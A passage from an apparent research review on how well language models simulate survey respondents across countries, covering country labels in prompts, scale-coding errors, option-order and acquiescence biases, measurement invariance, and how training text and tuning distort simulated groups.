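Given those clues, the apparent national differences may come from the mix of people in each sample and not from the country label. To test this, Wang gave every simulated respondent the name of a wrong country and left the other facts alone. If only the mix mattered, the change would make no difference. On questions whose scales run in the usual direction, the answers' correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right label, 0.40 with no label and 0.34 with a wrong one, so the model was using the name.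 Yet with wrong labels, the answers matched the named countries hardly any better than the real ones, and they matched both poorly.

The simulations barely predicted individual people's answers. Within each country, Wang correlated the simulated answers with those of the people described, and the median correlation was at most 0.028 for any combination of model and prompt. A regression on age, gender, education, income and left–right position reached 0.21, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the survey answers themselves. Even so, a correlation of 0.028 accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the differences between people's answers. When Wang repeated the simulation, 95% of the variation among a country's simulated respondents was random, so two simulated Danes differed mostly by chance rather than because of their personas.

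Accurate averages for a country did not mean accurate predictions of individuals there. Across questions, the simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.91 in Switzerland and 0.75 in Israel. But the correlation for individuals was 0.014 in Switzerland and 0.077 in Israel, which was the highest of any country.

Wang also compared the models with a method any survey researcher could use, which estimates a country's average answer as the mean of the real averages in the other countries of its region. Its median error was 5.6% of the scale's length, against 18% for Qwen, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. It ranked the countries about as well as Qwen did, with a median correlation of 0.55. Qwen's main weakness was the level of its country averages. They were spread only 0.28 times as widely as the real ones and were too high on average for every country, by 0.36 points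 in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria.

Averaging the neighbors works only if someone has already asked the question in those countries. Wang therefore still sees a use for models in exploratory rankings of countries where comparable survey data do not exist. The topics must be ones on which the model has already done well against real data.

### Rankings that came out backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries in roughly the reverse of their true order. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. A model that had no information about the subject would produce a correlation near zero. A strongly negative one suggests that Qwen had the right associations but attached them to the wrong numbers.

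In the European Social Survey, 1 on this question means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", so more tolerant countries have lower averages. Survey researchers call such questions reverse-coded. Respondents see the labels on a card, but Wang's prompt gave the model only the abbreviated question and the line "Scale: 1-5", which doesn't show which end means agreement. Thirteen of the 42 questions were reverse-coded, including ten of the 11 that came out backwards.

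Wang then repeated 22 of the questions with the ends of each scale named in words. The country label had made results worse on reverse-coded questions when the scales showed only numbers, but with the ends named it improved eight of the ten reverse-coded questions in the main comparison and all the questions that were not reverse-coded. Qwen's median correlation for the 22 questions rose from 0.32 to 0.65, while the same personas without a country label reached only 0.39. Llama showed the same effect.

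This weakens the comparison with neighboring countries, because 39 of the 42 questions in that test used numbered scales without named ends. A model that reads a scale upside down will get the levels wrong as well as the order. Wang did not run all 42 questions with named ends, so part of Qwen's deficit may be due to the prompt. The finding about individuals is better supported, because naming the ends raised the correlation within countries only from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below the regression's 0.21.

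### A stereotype or a sensible cue?

Wang concludes that the label works as a "country-level assumption", meaning that the model attaches a single expectation to a country's name and does not revise it when given facts about the person. The expectation might come from survey results in the training text or from common beliefs about the country. Comparing averages cannot show which, because common beliefs may be partly true. Wang cites research in which people agreed about a nation's character, but their judgments did not match the personalities its citizens reported.

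A more charitable reading is that the model relies on country because country is informative. Someone trying to guess how much a stranger trusts the police might reasonably ask where the stranger lives if they could learn only one fact.

Data from Wightman and colleagues support part of this reading. Each model in their study gave one fixed set of answers, so the differences in similarity scores come entirely from the people, and anything that predicts the scores must also predict something about how Europeans answer. Depending on the model, country alone accounted for 7% to 28% of the variation between people, at least as much as 15 social traits together, including education, income and religion. Country and those traits combined accounted for 28% to 43%.

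The researchers also checked whether countries differ only because their populations have different social mixes. For example, Bulgarians might be less similar to the models because more of them are poor. After the researchers reweighted every national sample to the same social mix, the differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

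But how much country matters depends on the questions. The full set includes topics such as climate change and European unification, on which national politics and media may shape opinion. Twenty-one of the questions describe a person's values and ask how similar the respondent is to that person. On those, country accounted for much less of the variation for most models, and less than the social traits did.

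A good forecaster would therefore start with the country and then adjust for the person's religion, education and income. Wang's models started with the country but made almost none of these adjustments. Qwen became less accurate when it received facts about education, work and income. Wang argues that additional valid cues would not make a model less accurate if it weighed them properly.

That argument is less decisive than it seems, because household income alone caused nearly all of the loss. Wang's personas gave income as a decile, which ranks a household against others in the same country. A Bulgarian and a Norwegian in the sixth decile have very different incomes, and a model that treated them as equally well off would blur the gap between the two countries. A small model might misread this one fact without relying on any stereotype. The wrong-label test also fits poorly with a strict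 version of Wang's reading. If the country's name alone set the answers, the simulated people should have answered like people from the country on the false label, and they did not.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that small models make poor use of personal details. It does not show where their picture of each country comes from because, as Wang notes, its design does not separate accurate knowledge from stereotype.

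A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure how far apart its representations of two countries are. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared these distances in three models with differences between 43 countries' answers to the World Values Survey and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.52. Geographic distance correlated with the survey differences at 0.25. The link between the models and the survey remained after the researchers controlled for geographic distance and world region, so the models' distinctions reflect more than geography, though partly accurate stereotypes could produce the same result.

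### Whether newer models do better

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were small even in 2024, and Wang lists their size among the study's limits. Daryani and colleagues found much better country averages with current commercial models. When the prompt named a country, the models placed it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. Gemini was the most accurate and Qwen the least. Naming the country reduced the distance by 61% to 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in Tao and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different countries and asked for answers in different ways.

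Newer models also kept countries further apart. Gemini's and GPT's country positions were spread about as widely as the real ones on both axes. Claude's spread was 0.65 times the real one on the traditional–secular axis, and Qwen's was 0.77 times the real one on the self-expression axis. Both are still much closer to the real spread than the 0.28 Wang measured.

The two studies differ in more than model size. Daryani and colleagues asked each model to estimate what percentage of a country's people would give each answer, a method that also did better than simulating people one at a time in tests on Americans. They then combined the answers into two coordinates, so errors on separate questions could offset each other.

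Models may also match survey results by recalling them from training. The World Values Survey has published results for decades, and Wightman and colleagues consider it highly likely that the models' training data included both its questions and its findings. A model could place Egypt correctly on a famous map by recalling the map, but that would be of little use to a researcher with a new question about Egypt. The models were not simply repeating the latest figures, however. When the prompt gave no year, their answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the most recent one.

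In a harder test, Abels and colleagues tried 12 models, from one with about 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, on World Values Survey questions outside the ten that define the map. When given a country label, larger models were not clearly more accurate than smaller ones. On the map itself, Gemma's answers moved toward each named country but stopped short of it. Nine of the study's ten countries have extreme positions on the map, which makes them especially hard to simulate, but a default Western answer would also be most misleading for these countries.

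Neither group tested how well models recover individual people's answers, so large models may make better use of a Bulgarian's age and education than Wang's did, but the available evidence is not encouraging. Digital twins of Americans, given hundreds of each person's earlier answers, reached a correlation of only about 0.20 with that person's actual answers. Wang cites a 2025 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which ordinary regression predicted people's life satisfaction across 64 countries better than four language models did.

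### Africa, Asia and Latin America

Much of the detailed evidence above is European, but *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 countries, including Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Kenya, India, China, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using a local language for each country. They measured how much closer each model came to a country's real answers when predicting how someone from there would respond than when answering in English with no country named.

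The average gap between GPT-5.4's answers and the human answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a perfect prediction would leave a gap, because the model gives one answer, while people in the same country give many different ones. The table shows the improvement for each of the four general models and for three models built for particular languages.

| Model | Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, in Arabic | India, in Hindi | Russia, in Russian |
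|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.121 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Local model (Jais, Airavata or YandexGPT) | −0.022 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

None of the local models matched GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and Jais, which specializes in Arabic, moved away from the real answers. The local models were much smaller, so this doesn't show that local training is useless. Gemini's figures also leave out many questions it refused to answer, especially in Arabic.

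Three of the four general models improved most for Jordan, and all four improved little for the United States, Canada and Great Britain. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 for Britain. The default answers were already closer to British opinion, so there was less to correct, and the corrections needed were finer. The larger improvement for Jordan therefore does not mean that models simulate Jordanians better than Britons. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar differences between countries more easily than small ones.

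The results by topic fit that explanation. All four models improved most on religion, where the differences between Egypt and China are large and well known. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how trusting Indians are and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic than average.

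In Europe, trust in institutions was among the topics Wang's small models reproduced best, with correlations near 0.80 for the police, parliament and the legal system. The two studies measured different things, but that may not be the only reason their results differ. Wang suggests that models recover what people say publicly about a country better than what its residents say about themselves. European countries with a reputation for good government also tend to have citizens who trust it. Someone reading about China in English would be less likely to expect high trust there.

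Models show a related bias when they give advice. Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three leading models personal dilemmas from users in ten countries and compared the replies with survey data on individualism, the priority of personal choice over family and group. Overall, the replies were more individualist than the survey data, and the gap for Nigeria was more than twice the average. Japan was the only country where the replies were less individualist than the people surveyed, reflecting a traditional stereotype.

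Japan was also among the countries that the models in Daryani and colleagues' study placed least accurately, along with Thailand, Taiwan and South Korea. Thailand had the largest average error, 0.40, and Iran the smallest, 0.09. Distance from the West therefore doesn't predict accuracy in any simple way when the prompt names a country. A strongly religious society may be easier to place than one whose values have changed without outsiders noticing, but four badly placed countries are too few to establish a pattern.

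Sub-Saharan Africa is the region these studies cover least. Daryani and colleagues included only Nigeria and Zimbabwe from the region, and Wedgwood and colleagues included only Kenya. Abels and colleagues tested one African country, Ghana, where the usual prompts, including the country label, produced much larger errors than in Britain. Personas that describe a person's values reduced those errors, but building them requires survey answers from Ghanaians. Wightman and colleagues recommend testing models against the Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, long-running regional surveys that studies of language models have used far less than the World Values Survey.

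## How much of the result depends on how the question is asked?

A model's survey answers show whom it represents only if they stay roughly the same when a researcher asks the same question in a slightly different way. Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt altered ChatGPT's ratings, and the small models in Wang's study ranked countries in reverse order when the prompt did not label the ends of the scale. Other researchers have deliberately varied the format one feature at a time. Most of them gave the model no persona, so their results are mainly relevant to claims that a model's default answers resemble those of Americans, Swedes or liberals.

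### The order and lettering of the options

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions covered basic facts such as sex, health insurance and income. The survey data included about 3.2 million people. The researchers labeled the answer options A, B and so on, then measured the probability each model assigned to each letter.

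Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each model's answers were about equally spread on both questions. One cause was a bias toward the letter A. In the study's illustration, the options for the birth question are "A. Yes" and "B. No", and the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. Excluding other tokens, that makes yes 88% likely. With the options swapped, A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.15, so yes falls to 16%.

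Survey researchers deal with order effects in people by randomizing the order and averaging. Here the average is 52%, which would mean that half the population had just given birth. Across the study, once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had averaged over the orders, base models' answers were close to an even split whatever the question. Tuned models varied more, but all were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census on only six of the 25 questions.

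This undermines many claims about whose opinions a model shares. If a model answers 50–50 on everything, a group that splits 55–45 will seem better represented than one that splits 90–10, even though the model has no information about either. The researchers found this pattern in the census data and in the opinion surveys that Durmus and colleagues had used. The pattern also fits a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that base models best represented moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes. Those were the groups whose answers came closest to an even split.

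Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of their time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions with survey data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or had the model reply with an option's number instead of its words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two studies could therefore match the same model to different countries just because they listed the options in opposite orders.

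### Forced choices and free text

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 propositions, such as "the rich are too highly taxed". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz places the respondent on two axes, left–right and libertarian–authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

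When they were not forced to choose, all ten models tested failed to pick an option for at least about a quarter of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, the model stressed in 95% that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides. A forced answer may therefore describe a position that the model's users would rarely see.

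The researchers then asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

Minor rewording also changed the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion on a proposition, instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, shifted its position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. The direction of the models' political lean is much better established than its size. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar finding by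 Rozado, that models lean the same way on a variety of tests.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on prompts that made it choose between saving people in one country or another. Khan and colleagues also obtained a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The ranking therefore depends on the format, but it may still reflect a weak, consistent preference that appears only when there is no neutral answer to choose.

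### Reading probabilities or written answers

Even when the question and options are fixed, the result depends on how researchers extract the answer. Those who read it from the probabilities of the option letters assume that the model's first token is its answer, but a tuned model may begin with "As an AI" and only later name an option. A 2024 study by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that the most likely option letter at the first token often differs from the answer the model writes.

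*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 14 "decision models" with 47 ordinary language models. Decision models are a new commercial product that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale and writes no text. They became available through a common interface in September and October 2026. Each model received 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and answered 68 questions about work as that person. A score from 0 to 1 combined five kinds of similarity to the answers of 263 real employees, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between questions.

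A researcher still has to turn the probabilities into one answer per person. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 5%, 15%, 35%, 40% and 5% to the answers 1 to 5. The mean is 3.25, which rounds to 3, but the most likely answer is 4, and a random draw could give any of the five. The best decision model, Jev 1.13, scored 0.68 with rounding, 0.79 with the most likely answer and 0.70 with random draws. For all 14 models, random draws made the distribution of answers more realistic but weakened the match to the human correlations, because software drew each answer separately. Researchers who choose the method after seeing the scores can therefore hide either the less realistic distribution or the weaker match to the correlations.

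OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was available both as an ordinary model and as a decision model. Its similarity to the human correlations was 0.57 when it wrote its answers and 0.34 when it returned probabilities that the researchers rounded. But the prompts also differed, and the two services may not have run exactly the same model.

Written answers also depend on the settings. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The models either gave a number at once or explained themselves first, and either picked each token at random from the likelier ones or always picked the likeliest. The table compares Mistral's results when it explained itself first with differences between real countries. Each figure is an average squared difference, with answers on a scale from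 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Average squared difference |
|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 |
| Mistral and United States, random draws | 0.022 |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 |
| Mistral and United States, likeliest token | 0.188 |

With one setting, Mistral differed from Americans about as much as some Western countries differ from one another. With the other, it differed from them more than Germany did from Iran, the most distant pair of countries in the study. The setting that gave the best averages also produced unrealistically strong correlations between answers. When Libovický compared tables of the correlations between all pairs of questions, the distance between Mistral's table and the American one was 1.62, while the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

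### Agreeing whatever the statement

Some people tend to agree with any statement, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. Questionnaire writers guard against it by including statements with opposite meanings. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool".

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such pairs to separate a respondent's trait from a habit of choosing one end of the scale. If m is the middle of the scale, F the average answer to statements that express the trait and R the average answer to statements that express its opposite, then:

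trait = m + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 5 and includes both statements that indicate anxiety, such as "I worry about things", and statements that indicate calm. An anxious person might answer 4 to the first kind and 2 to the second. Half the difference between these answers is 1, and adding it to the scale's midpoint of 3 gives a trait estimate of 4. The two answers average 3, so the bias toward agreeing is 0. A model that answers 4 to both kinds has a trait estimate of 3, which is average, and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire contained only the first kind of statement, the person and the model would appear equally anxious.

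In one study, 56 tuned models answered a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. For anxiety and related traits, the correlation between agreement with items describing these traits and agreement with items describing their opposites was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The researchers estimated the share of differences between respondents that comes from response bias as (1 + correlation) / 2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits measured, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

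Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so a general eagerness to please does not explain the bias. It was smaller in commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. Across all the tests that allowed the comparison, their average bias was less than half that of open models but about two and a half times that of the average human profile.

The percentages describe differences between models, and the models' trait estimates were all close to the middle of the scale. When respondents barely differ in a trait, even a moderate bias will account for most of the differences in their answers. The study is therefore strong evidence against statements such as "this model is more conscientious than that one". It is weaker evidence on whether a simulated nurse answers differently from a simulated soldier, because the models were not given personas.

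The Lithuanian study did use personas, and the problem remained. On a five-point scale, real employees rated "I usually resist new ideas" 1.86 on average. Microsoft-Decision-1, answering as 100 of those employees, averaged 3.86. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė concluded that the model was treating most negative statements as positive ones. Every model they tested separated positive and negative statements less clearly than people did.

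### The language of the prompt

If a model learned about Egypt partly from Arabic text, asking in Arabic might bring its answers closer to those of Egyptians. The benefit seems to be small. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) repeated a test of 30 everyday situations in the local languages of 16 societies. Average errors were 0.02 to 0.11 scale points lower than with English prompts, and the models' answers differed more between societies. To check whether these larger differences were accurate, the researchers combined four societies with four languages. In two of the four models, the extra variation matched the real differences better than with English prompts.

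Language can also push models in opposite directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* compared advice given in English and in the user's own language, with the user's country stated both times. Switching to the user's language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), GPT and DeepSeek each expressed significantly different values on two cultural dimensions when the language switched from English to Chinese, but most comparisons showed no significant difference. Libovický asked questions in English, German and Czech and found only a weak link between using a country's language and matching its people.

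When a model's answers change after translation, the cause may be the wording rather than culture. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which scores differed by 5–20% between translations of the same question. A study that compares one English original with one Arabic translation cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the particular wording.

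### Whether the noise is larger than the differences

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* combined several of these sources of error in one test. It covered 12 models, many of them small, and the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The researchers used 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question they calculated:

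noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread across models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the average distance between GPT-4o's default position and a country in Tao and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, moved by at most 0.11 units.

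The "signal" in this ratio is the variation between models, not between countries. If all models gave nearly the same answer, a little noise would push the ratio above 1, even if that answer was far from what most people in the world believe. So the ratio is a good test of whether one model is more Western than another, but not of whether models in general lean Western. That broader finding held up, since with neutral instructions all ten models that the researchers could place fell in the self-expression half of the map. The other two could not be placed because Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, which was built for Arabic, refused to answer about national pride.

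Naming a country in the prompt does not remove the instability. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the real answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Software that optimized the prompt using real survey answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. Much of the gap therefore came from the prompt, but people from another country would still have been a better substitute than the models. Daryani and colleagues got much better results with newer models and a different kind of request.

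### Whether the question means the same thing

A perfectly stable answer can still be impossible to interpret. GPT-4o and three other models in the audit always answered 10, the maximum, when asked how justifiable homosexuality is. This consistency does not show that the models have the attitude a person would express with a 10.

Researchers who compare groups need measurement invariance, meaning that a question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. For a question j, the usual model is:

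answer = τⱼ + λⱼ × attitude + noise

Here τⱼ is the starting level of the answers, and λⱼ is how much they change with the attitude. Under strong invariance, both are the same in all groups. Suppose two countries are equally trusting, but politeness raises every answer in one of them by a point. Then τⱼ differs, and comparing averages will show a difference in trust that does not exist. Under metric invariance, only λⱼ is the same, so researchers can compare how trust relates to other things but not its average level.

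Invariance is hard to achieve even between countries, where translations differ and customs affect how people answer. But the respondents are all people who could have the attitude in question, and researchers can use thousands of them to find and drop questions that work differently between countries. A model may not have the attitude at all, and statements such as "I like to go to parties" presuppose a body and a social life. It is also unclear whether one respondent should be a model, a single run or a persona. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that where invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if they have it at all.

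In 2023, Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard personality questionnaire, and the answers did not group into the five traits found in people. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a questionnaire's consistency, can be high despite this problem. Meyer and colleagues found values of 0.85 to 0.96 for models on tests whose statements nearly all pointed the same way, which would normally indicate a coherent trait. On tests that balanced statements pointing in opposite directions, the models' consistency fell to about zero.

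In a silicon sample, the persona's supposed attitude only has to affect the simulated answers as a real attitude affects real ones; the model itself need not have attitudes. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how closely the grouping of simulated answers matched the human grouping, where 0.85 is the usual threshold for fair similarity. The typical ordinary model scored 0.82 and the best 0.87, while no decision model reached the threshold. Some models come close to meeting this part of the requirement, but similar grouping alone does not make averages comparable.

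### People are inconsistent too

Question order and wording affect people's answers too, so it may seem unfair to dismiss models for the same fault. That objection clearly holds in one case. Khan and colleagues found that a model's positions on a few cultural dimensions poorly predict its positions on the others, but the same was true of real countries. The mistake is generalizing from a few dimensions, whether the answers come from models or people.

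The defense also works if a model reproduces a human effect in the right direction and at about the right size. The evidence is mixed. Libovický cites a 2025 study by Rupprecht and colleagues that found human-like biases in models' survey answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite Tjuatja and colleagues, who found that models' biases were not human-like and that models reacted to changes of wording that do not affect people. People tend to favor options near the top of a list, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favored the letter A even when it appeared lower down.

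Fewer studies compare the size of the effects directly. Röttger and colleagues consider models far more unstable than people, but they did not test people. Khan and colleagues compared changes of format with differences between countries, so their study does not show how much the same changes would affect people. Meyer and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because people and models took the same tests, and the defense fails in that comparison.

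Human errors partly cancel out because different people have different habits. In a silicon sample, one model answers for everyone, so its habits affect the whole sample and adding more personas does not help. Randomizing the order of the options removes errors that depend on order. If the answers after randomizing still predict real ones better than a simple guess does, the instability of the raw answers matters little.

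### Checks for a credible study

These studies suggest eight checks:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers fix the prompt, the settings and the method of turning output into answers. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan publicly.
2. They randomize the order and letters of the options, name both ends of every scale and otherwise keep the survey's own wording. In the cultural audit, replacing "How important is God" with "the role of God" raised the typical noise-to-signal ratio for that question from 0.95 to 1.45.
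3. They try several versions of the instructions, with and without a neutral option, and report the range of results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually by only a point or so out of ten.
4. They draw enough answers. Libovický needed about 100 per question for stable averages and several hundred for stable distributions, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten.
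5. They include statements that point in opposite directions, and at least one whose human answer is already known.
6. They report refusals instead of dropping them, since models tend to refuse the questions on which cultures differ most.
7. They compare the model with an even split, with the answers of other real people and with a second human sample of the same size. In one comparison from the Lithuanian study, eight language models scored higher than a typical second sample of 100 real employees, so the score could not show which models were truly lifelike.
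8. They repeat the tests for every new version of a model. In eight of the ten product lines that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė followed, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor, and GPT-6.1 Sol came last of all 47 ordinary models.

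## How do training data and tuning distort the people simulated?

Better formatting removes some errors from simulated answers, but the answers still vary too little and misrepresent some groups. Researchers blame the model's training text, the tuning that made it an assistant, or the way it uses a persona. These explanations are hard to separate because most studies test finished commercial models, in which all three causes operate at once. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one cause and hold the others fixed.

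### Who wrote the text

A model trained on Arabic text can still miss clues about Arab culture. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models on 250 Arabic posts from X that make sense only with something from Arab culture in them, such as a post about cooking an Arab lunch. They blanked out the dish, name or place and compared the probabilities that each model gave to Arab and Western ways of filling the gap. A model that used the cultural clues would rarely give the Western item the higher probability. Most models did so in 40% to 60% of comparisons, about the same as on posts with no cultural clue. Some filled the gap with alcoholic drinks after a mention of Islamic prayer.

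Models trained only on Arabic also gave Western-leaning results, perhaps because much Arabic text is about Western subjects. To check, Naous and colleagues built simple models from six collections of Arabic text. These models only count which words follow which, so their results directly reflect the text. Arabic Wikipedia, which developers often treat as high-quality material, gave the most Western results. International news and general web pages came next, and local news and tweets were the least Western. But nobody retrained a large model on a different mix of text, and Naous and colleagues say only that Western content "could be" a main cause.

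Later work suggests that the amount of text is only part of the problem. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) translated the posts into English and found that models usually adapted to the Arab setting better in English than in Arabic. In Arabic, models had trouble with rare names, as expected, but also with some that appear more than a million times in a large sample of web text. Many of these names are also ordinary words, such as "Makloube", a dish whose name also means "flipped". When picking out place names from Arabic passages, Llama 3.3 70B found 96% of Western places and 81% of Arab ones, but in English it found almost all of both. The apparent preference for the West is therefore partly a difficulty with reading Arabic, which may help explain why asking survey questions in a country's own language improves simulations so little.

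*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine Asian languages. The models gave the Western item a higher probability in 30–40% of comparisons. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) asked OLMo-7B about food and clothing in 110 cultures and traced its answers back to its training text, which is public. The model gave more items it had memorized in connection with a culture when that culture appeared often in the text, and it gave none for some rare cultures. This is a correlation in one small model. All these studies also concern food, names and places, and a model that suggests Western dishes for a Syrian cook could still reproduce Syrians' views on divorce accurately.

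Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested how training data affects the opinions a model expresses. They further trained Llama 2 13B, an old open model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: newspaper articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web pages. Every version then received the same kind of English-language tuning. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on web pages agreed, while the version trained on scripted news denied it.

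Since only the documents differed, the experiment shows that training text can change the opinions a model expresses. It doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models, where such articles are mixed with far more text from other sources. The articles are not rare, though. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one large public training collection to state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Messing, a member of the team, later found that newer models completed phrases from such news much more often than the models in the original study. A model trained on this material learns what the government publishes about China, which may differ from what a Chinese citizen would tell an interviewer.

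### Text about a group and text by it

Writers seldom state which social groups they belong to. When the words "blind person" appear on a web page, for example, the author may well be sighted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that prompting a model to answer as a member of a group will therefore often produce an outsider's idea of that group.

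To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then put the same open questions to four chat models from 2023, including GPT-4, and told them to answer as a member of each group. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border, whereas a real respondent would be more likely to talk about immigration itself.

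The researchers compared the texts in six ways for each of the four models. On questions about what life is like for the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On questions about opinions, the pattern remained for non-binary people and people with impaired vision but not for White people. The pattern disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. The researchers suspect the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do, such as White Americans, who rarely bring up their own race.

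They also replaced some labels with names, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "Black man". Authors' names appear beside their writing more often than their race does, so names should reduce the distortion if the explanation is right. The answers often moved closer to those of real group members, though not all the way. This experiment is evidence that the label itself causes some of the distortion, but the link to the training text is still an inference, because the researchers changed only the prompt.

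### Why the answers vary too little

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that the models' answers flattened the differences among members of a group. They blame the way models learn from text, which rewards the likelier continuation. But the mathematics of that training suggests otherwise. If p(x) is the share of people who give answer x, and q(x) is the model's probability for it, training tries to minimize the average loss:

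loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

A model trained to predict text has the lowest average loss when the probability it gives each answer matches how often people give that answer. If 70% of a group says yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is large each time someone says no. Training on text prediction alone should therefore preserve minority answers, as long as the model can tell from the context which group is speaking. All four models in the experiment had also been tuned, so the results cannot show which stage of training reduced the variation within groups.

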